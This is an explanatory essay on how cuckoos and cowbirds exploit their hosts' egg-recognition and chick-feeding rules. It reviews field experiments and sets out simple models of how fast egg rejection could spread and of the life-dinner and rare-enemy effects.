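# Why birds raise cuckoos and cowbirds, and whether exploitation makes behaviour coherent

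## What do brood parasites do, and why is host behaviour puzzling?

The reed warbler, a small songbird that nests in European reedbeds, is one of the birds that raise the young of the common cuckoo. A pair with a cuckoo in the nest feeds only that chick. Davies (1999) noted in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, a review of field experiments on such birds, that the parents keep feeding the chick even as it grows to six times their own weight, and even though its mouth is much brighter and redder than those of their own young.

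The cuckoo is a brood parasite, an animal that lays its eggs in another's nest and leaves the nest's owner, called the host, to raise its young. About 1% of bird species breed only in this way. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, count seven separate origins of the habit, three among cuckoos and one each among cowbirds, Old World finches, honeyguides and ducks. Most research concerns two species, the common cuckoo of Eurasia and the brown-headed cowbird of North America. Observers have recorded each laying in the nests of roughly 280 species, although Folk (2025), in *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds*, puts the number of regular hosts at around thirty for the cuckoo and fifty for the cowbird.

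### The common cuckoo

A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. She visits a host's nest in the late afternoon, during the host's laying period. She takes one of the host's eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, usually in under ten seconds. Reed warbler hosts lay at dawn and are more often away from the nest in the afternoon, so she is less likely to meet them then.

Cuckoos lay unusually quickly for birds. For *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) filmed cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in China. In nests that already held eggs, laying took 5.1 seconds on average, whereas birds that lay in their own nests take 20 to 103 minutes. Laying slowly is dangerous for a cuckoo because hosts attack her and sometimes kill her.

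Wang and colleagues also proposed that biting an egg helps the female cuckoo to lay, and that carrying it off is a by-product. In empty nests, where the cuckoos had nothing to bite, laying took 8.1 seconds. When the researchers put a soft blue stick in an artificial nest, the cuckoos bit it and laid as quickly as they had in nests with eggs. The samples were small (12 to 19 timed visits for each kind of nest), and the difference was clear only when the hosts were present, so the question is probably still open. Whatever the reason for the removal, the host has lost an egg that no later defence can recover.

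The cuckoo's egg also hatches before the host's eggs, because the female holds it in her body for an extra day and it has begun to develop by the time she lays it. A few hours after hatching, the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the host's eggs and any hatched young over the rim of the nest, balancing them in a hollow in its back. The reed warbler parents watch this without stopping it, as the Association for the Study of Animal Behaviour describes in its notes for teachers. The parents then feed the cuckoo for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it has left.

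The hosts raise none of their own young from that nest, and they lose time they could have spent on a new one. A species whose chick clears the nest this way is called an evicting parasite. (Ejection is the term for a host parent removing a foreign egg or chick.) Honeyguide chicks kill their nestmates with hooks on the bill, with much the same result.

### The brown-headed cowbird

The cowbird also visits the host's nest only briefly, but at the other end of the day. At a marsh in Manitoba, McMaster, Neudorf and colleagues (2004), in *A comparative analysis of laying times in passerine birds*, found that cowbirds laid on average 31 minutes before sunrise, earlier than any of the 21 other songbirds they timed. The visit lasts 41 seconds on average, according to Sealy, Neudorf and Hill (1995), in *Rapid laying by Brown-headed Cowbirds Molothrus ater and other parasitic birds*. The female regularly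 removes or damages a host egg. Her own egg needs 10 to 12 days of incubation, according to the bird guide All About Birds, and usually hatches before the host's.

Unlike the cuckoo chick, the cowbird chick does not evict the host's eggs or young after hatching. It spends 8 to 13 days in the nest competing with the host's young for food, helped by an earlier start and faster growth. It also begs harder. Audubon's *Necks Built for Begging Help Cowbird Chicks Outcompete Their Nestmates for Food* describes tests in which cowbird chicks held up their heads to beg more than twice as long as the chicks of the prothonotary warbler, a common host.

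A cowbird nestling leaves the host's chicks alive, even though it competes with them for food and has no genetic stake in their survival. Kilner, Madden and Hauber, in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that the host's chicks cause the parents to bring more food, so the cowbird grows faster than it would alone.

The kind of parasite matters a good deal to the host, because a nest with a cowbird can still produce some of the host's own young, while a cuckoo chick that survives leaves its hosts with none. In *Living with cowbird nest parasitism—and thriving*, Mumme and Lignac used eight years of records from 847 hooded warbler nests in Pennsylvania to estimate that a nest without a cowbird produced 1.29 young warblers on average and a nest with one produced 0.41. This 68% loss includes parasitised nests that failed altogether because the parents abandoned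 them or a predator found them.

How many young a host loses to parasitism depends partly on its size. Lorenzana and Sealy (1999), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Parasitism by the Brown-Headed Cowbird*, combined 44 studies of 25 host species and found that the average parasitised nest produced fewer host young than 79% of unparasitised nests. Heavier hosts lost less among the species that several teams had studied, but across all 25 species the link with weight was weaker and could have been chance. For the wood thrush and the red-winged blackbird, which both weigh around 50 grams, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero when failed nests were included. Some small hosts seldom raise any of their own young alongside a cowbird.

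This difference in harm to the host seems to have shaped the adult parasites as well. Feeney and colleagues observed that parasites whose chicks destroy the brood rely heavily on stealth, perhaps because a host that discovers one has good reason to abandon the nest and start again. Parasites that spare part of the brood can be less stealthy. Mockingbirds mob the shiny cowbird, a relative of the brown-headed species, in about 80% of its laying visits, and the cowbird endures the blows until it has laid.

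### Accepters, rejecters and decision rules

Biologists call a host that keeps a foreign egg or chick an accepter, and one that gets rid of it a rejecter. A rejecter may eject the egg, bury it or desert the nest. The yellow warbler, a cowbird host, buries eggs by building a new nest on top of the old clutch, and the pile can become very tall after repeated cowbird visits.

"Accept" and "reject" describe only what happens to the egg, and don't imply that the bird has made a considered judgement. The outcome depends on a decision rule, which is a fixed way of turning cues into action, such as "feed whatever begs in the nest" or "remove any egg that differs from the eggs I learned as mine". Following such a rule doesn't require thought, just as a thermostat doesn't think. The gray catbird shows how mechanical the process can be. According to Folk, a female takes her first egg as the standard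 for the rest, and in very rare cases, if someone replaces that egg quickly enough, she comes to reject her own eggs.

Where there is no parasite, the chicks begging in a nest are usually the parents' own, and feeding them without further checks does no harm. The same good rule can give an absurd result in a particular nest. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by a team of modellers called the MAD group, argues that many kinds of behaviour that look irrational come from rules adapted to surroundings that vary in space and time. If that is right, a warbler feeding an enormous cuckoo is poor evidence on its own that the warbler has a bad rule. To judge the rule, we would have to know how well it works across all the nests in which warblers use it, and whether a better one was available to them.

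### The arms race

The usual framework for the history of parasites and hosts comes from Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps responding to the other, their adaptations can escalate. Brood parasites and their hosts were one of the paper's main examples.

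In its simplest form, the cycle starts with a parasite that lays an egg quite unlike the host's and a host that keeps any egg it finds. Some hosts then happen to remove strange eggs. Where parasites are common enough, these hosts leave more young, and rejection spreads. The parasite then loses most of the eggs that stand out, so females whose eggs look more like the host's leave more young. Over many generations, the parasite's eggs become mimetic, meaning that they closely resemble the host's own. This favours hosts that notice smaller differences. Each step follows from differences in how many young survive, without any planning by the birds.

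Davies set out good evidence that the steps are real. Cuckoos cannot use some songbirds as hosts because the songbirds nest in holes that a cuckoo cannot enter, or feed their chicks seeds, which a young cuckoo cannot live on. These species rarely or never reject odd eggs, so rejection seems to be a product of contact with cuckoos rather than something all birds do. The common cuckoo consists of separate female lines, each of which favours one host species, and the lines whose hosts discriminate most lay the eggs that best match their hosts' own.

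Researchers have also observed one arms race in progress. The cuckoo-finch of Africa lays in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler-like bird. Each female prinia lays eggs with their own colour and pattern, and learns what they look like. Folk reports that the eggs of both species became measurably more varied over forty years. Some prinias now lay olive-green eggs that no cuckoo-finch has yet matched, which gives those females an advantage until one does.

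The escalation may eventually end. As the parasite's eggs come to look more like the host's, the host mistakenly throws out more of its own, and past some point it may do better to accept every egg. Alternatively, the parasite may switch to a new host species that does not yet reject eggs, and the cycle begins again there.

### Where the hosts do not fit

If every host were far along in such a race, we would expect nearly all hosts to be good at spotting foreign eggs and nearly all parasites to lay eggs that closely match their hosts'. Many cases fit this pattern. The black cuckoo of southern Africa lays eggs that match those of its shrike hosts, and the shrikes reject eggs that do not match. Prinias reject many cuckoo-finch eggs, even though cuckoo-finches produce some of the closest known copies of host eggs.

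But the same region has the Jacobin cuckoo, which lays a plain white egg among the spotted eggs of bulbuls, and the bulbuls apparently accept it. The best-known European case is the dunnock, a small garden bird with bright turquoise eggs. The cuckoo's egg in a dunnock nest is pale brown with dense spots, yet the dunnock keeps it. The rarity of parasitism doesn't easily explain this, because the dunnock is one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, and cuckoos use its nests about as often as those of hosts that have evolved rejection.

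Davies compared 109 host species in whose nests experimenters had placed eggs unlike the hosts' own. He called a species an accepter if it rejected fewer than about a quarter of these eggs, and a rejecter if it rejected more than three quarters.

| Hosts of | Accepters | In between | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos (Europe and Africa) | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| Cowbirds (North and South America) | 27 | 5 | 19 |

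The counts are rough because different teams used different model eggs and populations of one species can differ in how often they reject eggs. Still, over half of the cowbird hosts and a quarter of the cuckoo hosts keep eggs that a human can pick out at a glance.

The hosts' treatment of chicks is even more puzzling. Common cuckoo hosts that eject badly matched eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick if one hatches, even though the chick looks far less like their own young than those eggs look like their own. A few hosts of other cuckoos do throw out foreign chicks.

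Biologists have two main explanations for why some hosts accept a parasite's egg. Under evolutionary lag, the host would do better to reject the egg, but a better rule has not yet arisen or has not had time to spread. A host that keeps meeting the parasite should therefore eventually evolve to reject its eggs. Under evolutionary equilibrium, accepting does at least as well as any alternative open to the host, once the broken eggs, mistakes and abandoned nests that come with rejection are counted. The host can then keep accepting indefinitely, as long as those losses and the parasitism rate (the share of nests that receive a parasite's egg) stay the same. Davies thought that both probably occur in nature.

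The dispute bears on the more general question of whether exploitation pushes animals towards choices that consistently serve the same ends. Cuckoos and cowbirds benefit when the rules a host follows fail, so how hosts respond over many generations partly shows how strong that push is.

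## Which parental rules do cuckoos and cowbirds exploit?

A young cuckoo or cowbird needs its host to leave the egg in the nest, and later to bring enough food and put it in the chick's mouth. Hosts use quite different rules for eggs and for chicks, so a parasite whose egg is accepted still has to get the host to feed it.

### The learned template

Many hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that don't match this remembered template. Davies lists background colour, spotting and size among the features that hosts compare. Much of the learning seems to happen the first time a bird breeds, and young birds accept odd eggs more often than older ones do. If that first clutch includes a parasite's egg, the host may learn it as one of its own, an error called misimprinting.

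*Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* (Croston and Hauber, 2015) describes two other ways a host could spot a foreign egg. The host might remove whichever egg looks least like the rest of the clutch, without any memory of its own eggs. Or it might identify its own eggs shortly after laying them and compare the others in the nest with those.

A host using the odd-one-out rule should throw out its own eggs if most of the eggs in the nest are foreign. Tawny-flanked prinias rarely do this when experimenters put the prinias' own eggs in the minority. However, the proportion of foreign eggs does affect how often prinias reject a foreign egg that closely matches their own, so some hosts may combine methods. A template also has the advantage of working even when none of the host's own eggs are left in the nest.

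Hosts tolerate some difference from the template. Croston and Hauber painted the eggs of American robins, which are cowbird hosts, in two shades close to the natural blue-green. Over the next day, the robins threw out only one painted egg across 27 nests. In earlier trials, robins from the same population removed every model cowbird egg and 58% of models painted a third shade of blue.

The great reed warbler, a cuckoo host, also responds by degrees. When given foreign eggs in several colours, the warblers rejected blue ones, the closest match, least often and orange ones most often. They rejected fewer foreign eggs overall when their own clutch had been dyed in a mixture of colours, presumably because a foreign egg is harder to pick out in a varied clutch. Croston and Hauber found no such effect in robins. But they calculated that they would have needed 396 nests to reliably detect an effect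 as small as the one in their data, so their result is weak evidence either way.

A cuckoo's egg can therefore be an imperfect copy, as long as it falls within the range of eggs that the host tolerates. A host with a narrower range would throw out more of its own eggs by mistake.

### Getting the cuckoo's egg into the nest

In the 1980s, Nick Davies and Michael Brooke tested how cuckoos get past this defence, using reed warblers at Wicken Fen in eastern England. *The past, present and future of 'cuckoos versus reed warblers'*, an essay on the work, credits it with starting a new era of research on brood parasites. Davies and Brooke imitated cuckoos by putting model eggs in warbler nests, and changed parts of the cuckoo's normal routine to see which mattered.

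| What the experimenters did | How the reed warblers responded |
|---|---|
| Added a model resembling the warblers' eggs, in the afternoon during laying | Rejected about 3% |
| Added a model unlike the warblers' eggs | Rejected it at 69% of nests |
| Added a good match before the warblers had begun to lay | Rejected every one |
| Added a good match at dawn | Rejected more than in the afternoon |
| Added a good match and put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest | Rejected 56% |
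| Added an egg without taking one away | Did not reject more often |

Most of a female cuckoo's behaviour makes sense given these results. She waits until the warbler has begun laying, because an egg that appears earlier can't be the warbler's. She lays in the afternoon and spends only a few seconds at the nest, both of which make the warblers less likely to see her. Removing one of the warblers' eggs didn't make them less likely to reject the model egg, which suggests that the hosts don't count, or at least don't reject an egg because there is one too many.

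After the warblers saw a stuffed cuckoo, egg rejection rose from about 3% to 56%, even though the eggs were no easier to recognise. At least some of the warblers that normally accept a well-matched egg must therefore be able to detect something wrong with it. They seem to need less evidence from the egg when they have already seen a cuckoo.

Davies reported that reed warblers accepted 97% of matching model eggs but only 81% of real cuckoo eggs. They therefore rejected about one in five real eggs, despite the cuckoo's full laying routine.

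The female cuckoo may also exploit small birds' rule of leaving the nest when they hear a hawk, because her call may sound enough like a sparrowhawk's to have the same effect. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played recordings to Oriental reed warblers in two populations with different levels of parasitism. In both, the warblers left their nests more often for female cuckoo calls than for the calls of male cuckoos or doves. Hosts can't easily give up this rule, because a warbler that stayed to check whether the hawk was real would sometimes be killed.

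### Eggs outside the nest cup

How a bird treats an egg also depends on where the egg lies. Some birds return a displaced egg to the nest. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen first described this in greylag geese, which roll a nearby egg into the nest with the bill. This behaviour could matter to cuckoo hosts, because a cuckoo chick pushes their eggs over the rim and a female cuckoo sometimes lays beside the nest cup by mistake.

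Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts*, tested the Daurian redstart, a cuckoo host in China that nests in cavities and on ledges. They placed another redstart's egg, a plain white budgerigar egg or a white model egg two or three centimetres outside the nest cup and checked on it over three days.

The redstarts never brought a white egg back into the cup. They threw 27 of the 36 budgerigar eggs and 19 of the 22 models out of the nest, and left the rest where they lay. They also ignored 20 of the 33 redstart eggs, threw out 7 and retrieved only 6, even though these eggs had a good chance of passing as their own.

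Zhong and colleagues suggest that a defence against cuckoos interferes with egg retrieval. A redstart sitting in a dim cavity may see the egg on the rim but be unable to compare it with those beneath her, and its position alone may make it suspect. In two species of bunting that nest on the ground in better light, the parents rejected none of the eggs of their own species that researchers had placed outside the cup.

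This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The redstart eggs came from other females' nests, and redstarts are known to reject other redstarts' eggs that look different from their own, so some of the seven rejections may have been correct. The experiment also lacked a comparison with matching eggs placed inside the cup. Varied tits and marsh tits, by contrast, tend to retrieve even eggs that look nothing like theirs. It seems clear that many redstarts leave an egg that could be their own lying a few centimetres from the nest, which helps a parasite whose chick puts eggs there.

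### How much food to bring

Common cuckoo hosts will feed any chick in the nest, so a hatched cuckoo doesn't have to resemble their own young to be fed. It still needs a lot of food from parents whose own chicks are much smaller. Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own.

The cuckoo chick's size alone does not explain how often reed warblers feed it. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed the same as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks less often than they fed a cuckoo, and about as often as they fed a single warbler chick.

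The difference lay in the calls. To a human listener, a hungry cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. It calls about 5.6 times a second, compared with about 3.6 for a brood of reed warblers, 0.3 for a single reed warbler chick and one for a single blackbird or thrush chick.

The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush and played cuckoo calls whenever it begged. The warblers now fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood worked just as well. Playing a recording of one warbler chick at ordinary warbler nests did not raise the feeding rate, so the parents weren't responding to any extra noise at all. These experiments strongly support the idea that the cuckoo gets its food by sounding like a brood.

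In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that reed warblers set their feeding rate by combining what they see with what they hear. The visual signal is mainly the display of gapes, the brightly coloured mouths that chicks open wide when they beg. Together, the two signals reflect the chicks' needs more accurately than either does alone. This makes sense if the mouths mostly reflect the number and size of the chicks, while the calling increases as they get hungrier.

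A cuckoo chick is at a disadvantage because it has only one mouth to display. Kilner, Noble and Davies described its visual display as deficient, despite the mouth's size and colour, and concluded that the chick compensates with its calls. That would explain why it calls even faster than a whole brood. If it called only as fast as a brood, it would probably get too little food, because it would still look like a single chick.

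A cuckoo chick doesn't make its hosts work as hard as they could. Warblers will work harder for a while if an experimenter adds chicks to their brood, yet a cuckoo gets only about as much food as a normal brood. Davies suggested that a chick gains little by driving its hosts harder than they can sustain, since it needs them for about five weeks. In *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, Kilner and Davies (1999) tested several explanations for the chick's rapid call. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) review this and related work in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, and report that the cuckoo still demanded more food relative to its daily energy needs than warbler chicks did.

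Warbler chicks don't use the same trick. A warbler chick that called at the cuckoo's rate would make all the effort itself but share the extra food with its nestmates, whereas a cuckoo is alone in the nest and gets all the food its calls bring in.

### False mouths

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian relative of the common cuckoo, makes up for its single mouth in a different way. The chick has a patch of bare yellow skin under each wing, the same colour as the inside of its mouth. When a host arrives with food, the chick lifts a wing to show the patch, and the host sometimes tries to put food into it. The Japanese biologists Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda darkened the patches with dye and found that hosts brought food less often.

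The patch therefore seems to work as an extra gape. Rivers et al. (2014) cite the hawk-cuckoo alongside the common cuckoo as evidence that chicks raised alone can evolve displays that imitate the begging of host young. Parents judge the size of a brood by its begging, so the common cuckoo can make the brood sound larger and the hawk-cuckoo can make it look larger.

### Hosts that don't respond

The cuckoo's begging call doesn't make every bird bring more food. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls for an hour at a time beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos seldom use swallows as hosts. Males brought less food than they did when the speaker was silent or played swallow chicks, although the researchers had expected the swallows to bring more. Females also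 brought less when they heard cuckoos recorded in reed warbler nests, but showed no clear change when they heard a cuckoo that swallows had raised.

The comparison has some problems. The cuckoo recordings were three to six decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the silent hour always came first. The calls of swallow-raised cuckoos all came from one chick, recorded on a phone. Even so, the swallows showed no sign of working harder in response to cuckoo calls.

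The same calls do work on some birds that have no history with cuckoos, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment on red-winged blackbirds, an American species outside the common cuckoo's range. The blackbirds brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to the calls of cowbirds, which do parasitise them.

Hosts probably differ in how closely a fledgling's call has to resemble that of their own young. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* describes a cuckoo whose fledglings sound like the young of their main host, the brown babbler. Cuckoo fledglings raised by blackcap babblers, a secondary host, mostly do not sound like that host's young. This may be because blackcap babblers respond to a wider range of calls, so the cuckoo would gain little by matching the calls of their young.

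### Are parasite chicks irresistible?

Some animals respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of a natural cue, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the cue itself. Herring gulls, for example, preferred a model egg that was slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Davies found it intriguing that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than host eggs.

Biologists have often explained the success of parasite chicks in this way too. The cuckoo's red mouth, for example, might make parents bring more food. Noble, Davies and colleagues tested this in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (1999) by reddening the mouths of ordinary chicks in the nests of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. The parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others, so the colour didn't work as a supernormal stimulus for these three hosts.

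The same explanation has been popular for cowbirds, but a cowbird has to compete for each delivery of food. It might win because parents find it especially attractive or because it is better at getting its mouth to the food. To distinguish these, researchers have to see which chick the parents feed when a cowbird and a host chick are equally well placed.

Lichtenstein and Sealy (1998), in *Nestling competition, rather than supernormal stimulus, explains the success*, compared cowbird and warbler chicks in the nests of yellow warblers. Cowbirds received most of the food. The best predictor of which chick a parent fed was how high it reached, whatever its species. When a cowbird and a warbler chick reached the same height, the cowbird had no advantage. Cowbirds did better if they hatched a day or two before the warblers than if they hatched on the same day. This was because the older cowbirds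 were larger; they didn't beg any harder.

The parents therefore seem to follow a simple rule of putting food in the nearest open mouth. In a nest with only yellow warblers, that mouth usually belongs to a strong or hungry chick. A cowbird's size and vigorous begging bring its mouth closer to the parents, so it can get most of the food even if they don't find it especially attractive.

Dearborn (1998) found much the same in indigo buntings, another small host. Cowbird chicks got more than twice as much food as the buntings in the same nest. Dearborn then moved chicks between nests to separate the effect of size from that of species. Six-day-old buntings, which are as big as two-day-old cowbirds, got more food than two-day-old buntings and about as much as two-day-old cowbirds.

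Besides their size, the cowbirds in the bunting nests had the advantage of begging on more of the parents' visits, and they usually started sooner and stopped later. The longer-lasting neck muscles that Audubon described would help with this. But Dearborn found no evidence that cowbirds gained from any begging behaviour that bunting chicks lacked. Some cowbirds fluttered their wings, for instance, and the parents appeared to ignore it. The cowbirds did well by giving more of the signals that buntings already respond to.

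A hungry chick begs harder, and a cowbird may simply be hungrier because it is bigger. Dearborn and Lichtenstein describe experiments in which Lichtenstein fed some chicks by hand and kept food from others. Cowbirds begged less after a meal and more after going without. Brown-headed cowbirds begged about as hard as equally hungry yellow warbler chicks. At every level of hunger, shiny cowbirds begged harder than the thrush chicks in the same nest, so their begging exaggerated their need but still gave the parents some information about it.

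### When the cowbird is the smaller chick

If size and reach explain the cowbird's success, it should do badly beside larger chicks, and it generally does. Brown-headed cowbirds seem to do worse with northern cardinals than with red-winged blackbirds, although adults of all three species are similar in size. A newly hatched cardinal weighs about 3.5 grams, compared with 2.3 for both the cowbird and the blackbird. Other differences might also matter, since blackbirds are close relatives of cowbirds and their chicks may beg more like cowbird chicks.

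The rufous-bellied thrush of South America is a more extreme case. Its chicks weigh twice as much as the shiny cowbirds in the same nest and have yellow mouths, while the cowbirds' are red. Lichtenstein filmed nests with one thrush and one cowbird, and compared them with nests that held one large and one small thrush. The cowbird starved in 68.7% of the parasitised broods.

The thrushes responded to more than which mouth was nearest. In nests with only thrushes, two chicks that reached the same height were equally likely to be fed, but when a thrush and a cowbird were level, the parents favoured the thrush. Even when the cowbird reached higher, it was no more likely to be fed than the thrush. Parents sometimes took food back out of the cowbird's mouth when their own chick began to beg, and the cowbird ended up with only 53.6% of the items they offered it.

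This is good evidence that some hosts discriminate between chicks when they feed them, even if they don't throw the parasite out. These hosts didn't find the cowbird irresistible, but the films can't show which cue they used to tell it apart, because it was both smaller and a different colour.

### Using the host's own young

Even where a cowbird can outcompete its nestmates, it may do better with them than without them, because they attract extra food, as Kilner, Madden and Hauber found. According to innovations-report's *Parasitic cowbirds thrive with a less ruthless strategy than cuckoos*, a cowbird with two host chicks took over 50% of the feeds, compared with the 33% it would have received from an equal share.

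Suppose parents bring 6 food items an hour to a cowbird alone in the nest, and 15 to a nest it shares with two host chicks. With an equal share, the cowbird would get 5 and be better off alone. If it takes half, it gets 7.5 and is better off with company. Sharing the nest therefore benefits the cowbird only if the parents bring enough extra food when host chicks are present and the cowbird can take enough of it.

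Both conditions depend on the host and on the number of chicks. *Cowbird chicks do best with two warbler nest mates* (2022) reports that cowbirds in prothonotary warbler nests did better with two warbler chicks than with none or four. Four chicks presumably take too much of the food they help to bring in. In indigo bunting nests, Dearborn and a colleague found that the number of bunting chicks didn't affect a cowbird's growth, but a second cowbird slowed it.

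A cuckoo chick has to imitate a whole brood because it has destroyed the host's own. In some nests, a cowbird chick can leave the begging to the host's chicks and take most of the food the parents bring in response.

### Cues that are nearly always right

Each of these rules relies on a cue that is nearly always accurate in an unparasitised nest. There, an egg that looks about right is almost certainly the bird's own, rapid calling comes from several hungry chicks, and the mouth that reaches highest belongs to one of the parents' own young. Cuckoos and cowbirds produce the same cues even though their eggs and chicks are unrelated to the birds raising them.

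A bird that treats everything in its nest as its own is usually right. Davies put parasitism of reed warblers across Britain at 6% of nests, so a pair following this rule would be right about 94% of the time. Other rules would fail less badly in a parasitised nest but do more harm in the rest. If yellow warblers refused to feed the largest chick, for example, then in nests without a cowbird they would usually starve the chick most likely to survive.

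## How strong is selection when most parents never meet a parasite?

Whether selection replaces a rule that usually works, such as keeping every egg, depends on how often the rule fails and how much a better rule would save when it does. Multiplying the two gives the average benefit of the better rule. A danger that strikes one nest in twenty and destroys every egg in it therefore causes the same average loss as one that strikes every nest and destroys 5% of the eggs.

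A loss selects for a response only if the response can prevent it, so losing the egg that a cuckoo removes when she lays doesn't select for rejection.

### Running for life or for dinner

Dawkins and Krebs argued that the side with more to lose has an advantage in an arms race, which they called the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Other things being equal, selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits, so the rabbits should stay ahead. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, point out that Dawkins and Krebs knew a fox could starve after many failures, but reasoned that it might have bred by then.

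The life-dinner principle predicts stronger selection on the cuckoo than on its host, the reverse of its prediction for predators and prey. When a host ejects a cuckoo's egg, the young cuckoo dies, whereas a host that raises a cuckoo loses one brood and may breed again. Losing a brood is still a much greater loss than a predator's missed meal.

The rare-enemy effect arises because most potential victims of a rare enemy never encounter it, so a defence seldom makes any difference to the animals that have it. But each member of the rare species depends on getting past its victims' defences. McLean and colleagues credit the idea to Dawkins's book *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), while Queller and Strassmann's *Evolutionary Conflict* (2018) traces it to his earlier paper with Krebs.

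Every cuckoo alive today comes from a line of cuckoos that each fooled a host, since a cuckoo has no other way to grow up. But many of a reed warbler's ancestors never had a cuckoo in the nest. If cuckoos choose 6% of nests at random and a warbler nests four times in its life, it has only a 22% chance of ever receiving a cuckoo's egg. At a parasitism rate of 20%, the chance would be 59%.

This contrast gives a reason to expect cuckoos to be better at fooling hosts than hosts are at detecting cuckoos, but we need a calculation to find out how weak the selection on hosts is.

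### How quickly could rejection spread?

Suppose a host lays four eggs and a cuckoo replaces one of them with its own. An accepter then raises none of its own young from that nest. A rejecter always removes the cuckoo's egg, never makes a mistake and keeps its other three. If p is the parasitism rate, accepters keep 4(1 − p) eggs per nest on average, and rejecters keep 4(1 − p) + 3p. The rejecter's proportional advantage, which biologists call s, is its extra eggs divided by the accepter's total:

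s = 3p / [4(1 − p)]

A haploid model can convert this into a length of time. It assumes that one gene determines whether a bird rejects and that each bird carries a single copy of it, whereas real birds carry two. The ratio of rejecters to accepters then grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. A rise from 1% to 99% rejecters changes this ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase, so it takes ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) generations.

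| Parasitism rate | Eggs per nest, accepter | Eggs per nest, rejecter | Advantage of rejecting (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96 | 3.99 | 0.008 | about 1,220 |
| 5% | 3.80 | 3.95 | 0.04 | about 240 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.80 | 0.19 | about 53 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.50 | 0.75 | about 16 |

If a generation lasts two years, rejection would replace acceptance in about 2,400 years at a parasitism rate of 1%, about 500 years at 5%, and about 100 years at 20%. Parasitism can therefore change a species quickly by evolutionary standards even when most nests escape it, if it destroys the brood in the rest.

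The calculation is only an illustration. Real rejecters make mistakes, and when parasites are rare enough, hosts can lose more offspring to these mistakes than they save by rejecting parasitic eggs. The model also holds the parasitism rate constant, although cuckoos would presumably become scarcer as more hosts rejected their eggs. And it ignores the fact that some pairs that lose a nest have time to nest again that season.

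Starting at 1% also skips the stage when a new mutation is rare and easily lost. A mutation begins in one bird, which may die or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to cuckoos. In the standard model, a mutation with a 4% advantage escapes early loss only about 7 or 8% of the time, and one with a 19% advantage about 30% of the time. A low parasitism rate therefore slows evolution because more useful mutations disappear and the survivors spread more slowly. Even strong selection cannot produce rejection if no heritable tendency to reject ever arises.

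But an enemy can keep up the pressure for a very long time. Queller and Strassmann contrast enemies with the physical environment, which tends to change slowly and in random directions. An evolving enemy usually pushes its victims away from what would be best for them, so selection keeps favouring a defence. A 4% advantage can have a large effect if it lasts for hundreds of generations.

Fewer cowbird hosts than cuckoo hosts have intermediate rates of rejection. Davies argued that this is because cowbirds generally parasitise their hosts at higher rates, so rejection spreads quickly and researchers seldom observe a population partway through the change. The haploid model gives this some support. Rejecters take about 57 generations to increase from 25% to 75% of the population at a parasitism rate of 5%, but only 13 at 20%. However, a species may also look intermediate because each bird rejects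 some eggs and keeps others, which a model with two fixed types can't represent.

### When rarity outweighs the life-dinner principle

In predators and prey, the life-dinner principle predicts stronger selection on the prey, while the rare-enemy effect predicts stronger selection on the predators, because prey usually outnumber them. McLean and colleagues found no earlier model that compared the strength of the two effects, so they built one.

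Suppose there are R prey and F predators. Each predator makes a attacks a year, and a share k of these attacks succeed. (The paper calls this share p, but here p is the parasitism rate.) Each prey animal then faces aF/R attacks a year, and it also has a yearly death rate d from all other causes. McLean and colleagues assume that an animal's reproductive success is proportional to its lifespan, and they measure selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in k. For prey, which benefit when k falls, this works out as:

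selection on prey = aF / (dR + akF)

Selection on prey is therefore weak when prey greatly outnumber predators, or when most of them die of something else.

A predator has a death rate D from other causes, plus a risk of starvation that rises as it catches less. The model sets this risk at b/(ak), where b measures how badly failed hunts affect the predator:

selection on predators = b / (bk + Dak²)

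Comparing the two formulas shows that selection is stronger on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts, only if:

b < (ak)² × (F/R) × (D/d)

In an invented example, each predator attacks 200 times a year and succeeds 25% of the time. The yearly death rates from other causes are 0.5 for prey and 0.25 for predators, and b is 5. With one predator for every 1,000 prey, a prey animal faces an attack about once in five years. If it cut the attackers' success rate from 25% to 24%, it would live 0.36% longer on average. A predator that raised its success rate from 25% to 26% would live 1.1% longer, so selection on predators is about three times as strong as selection on prey.

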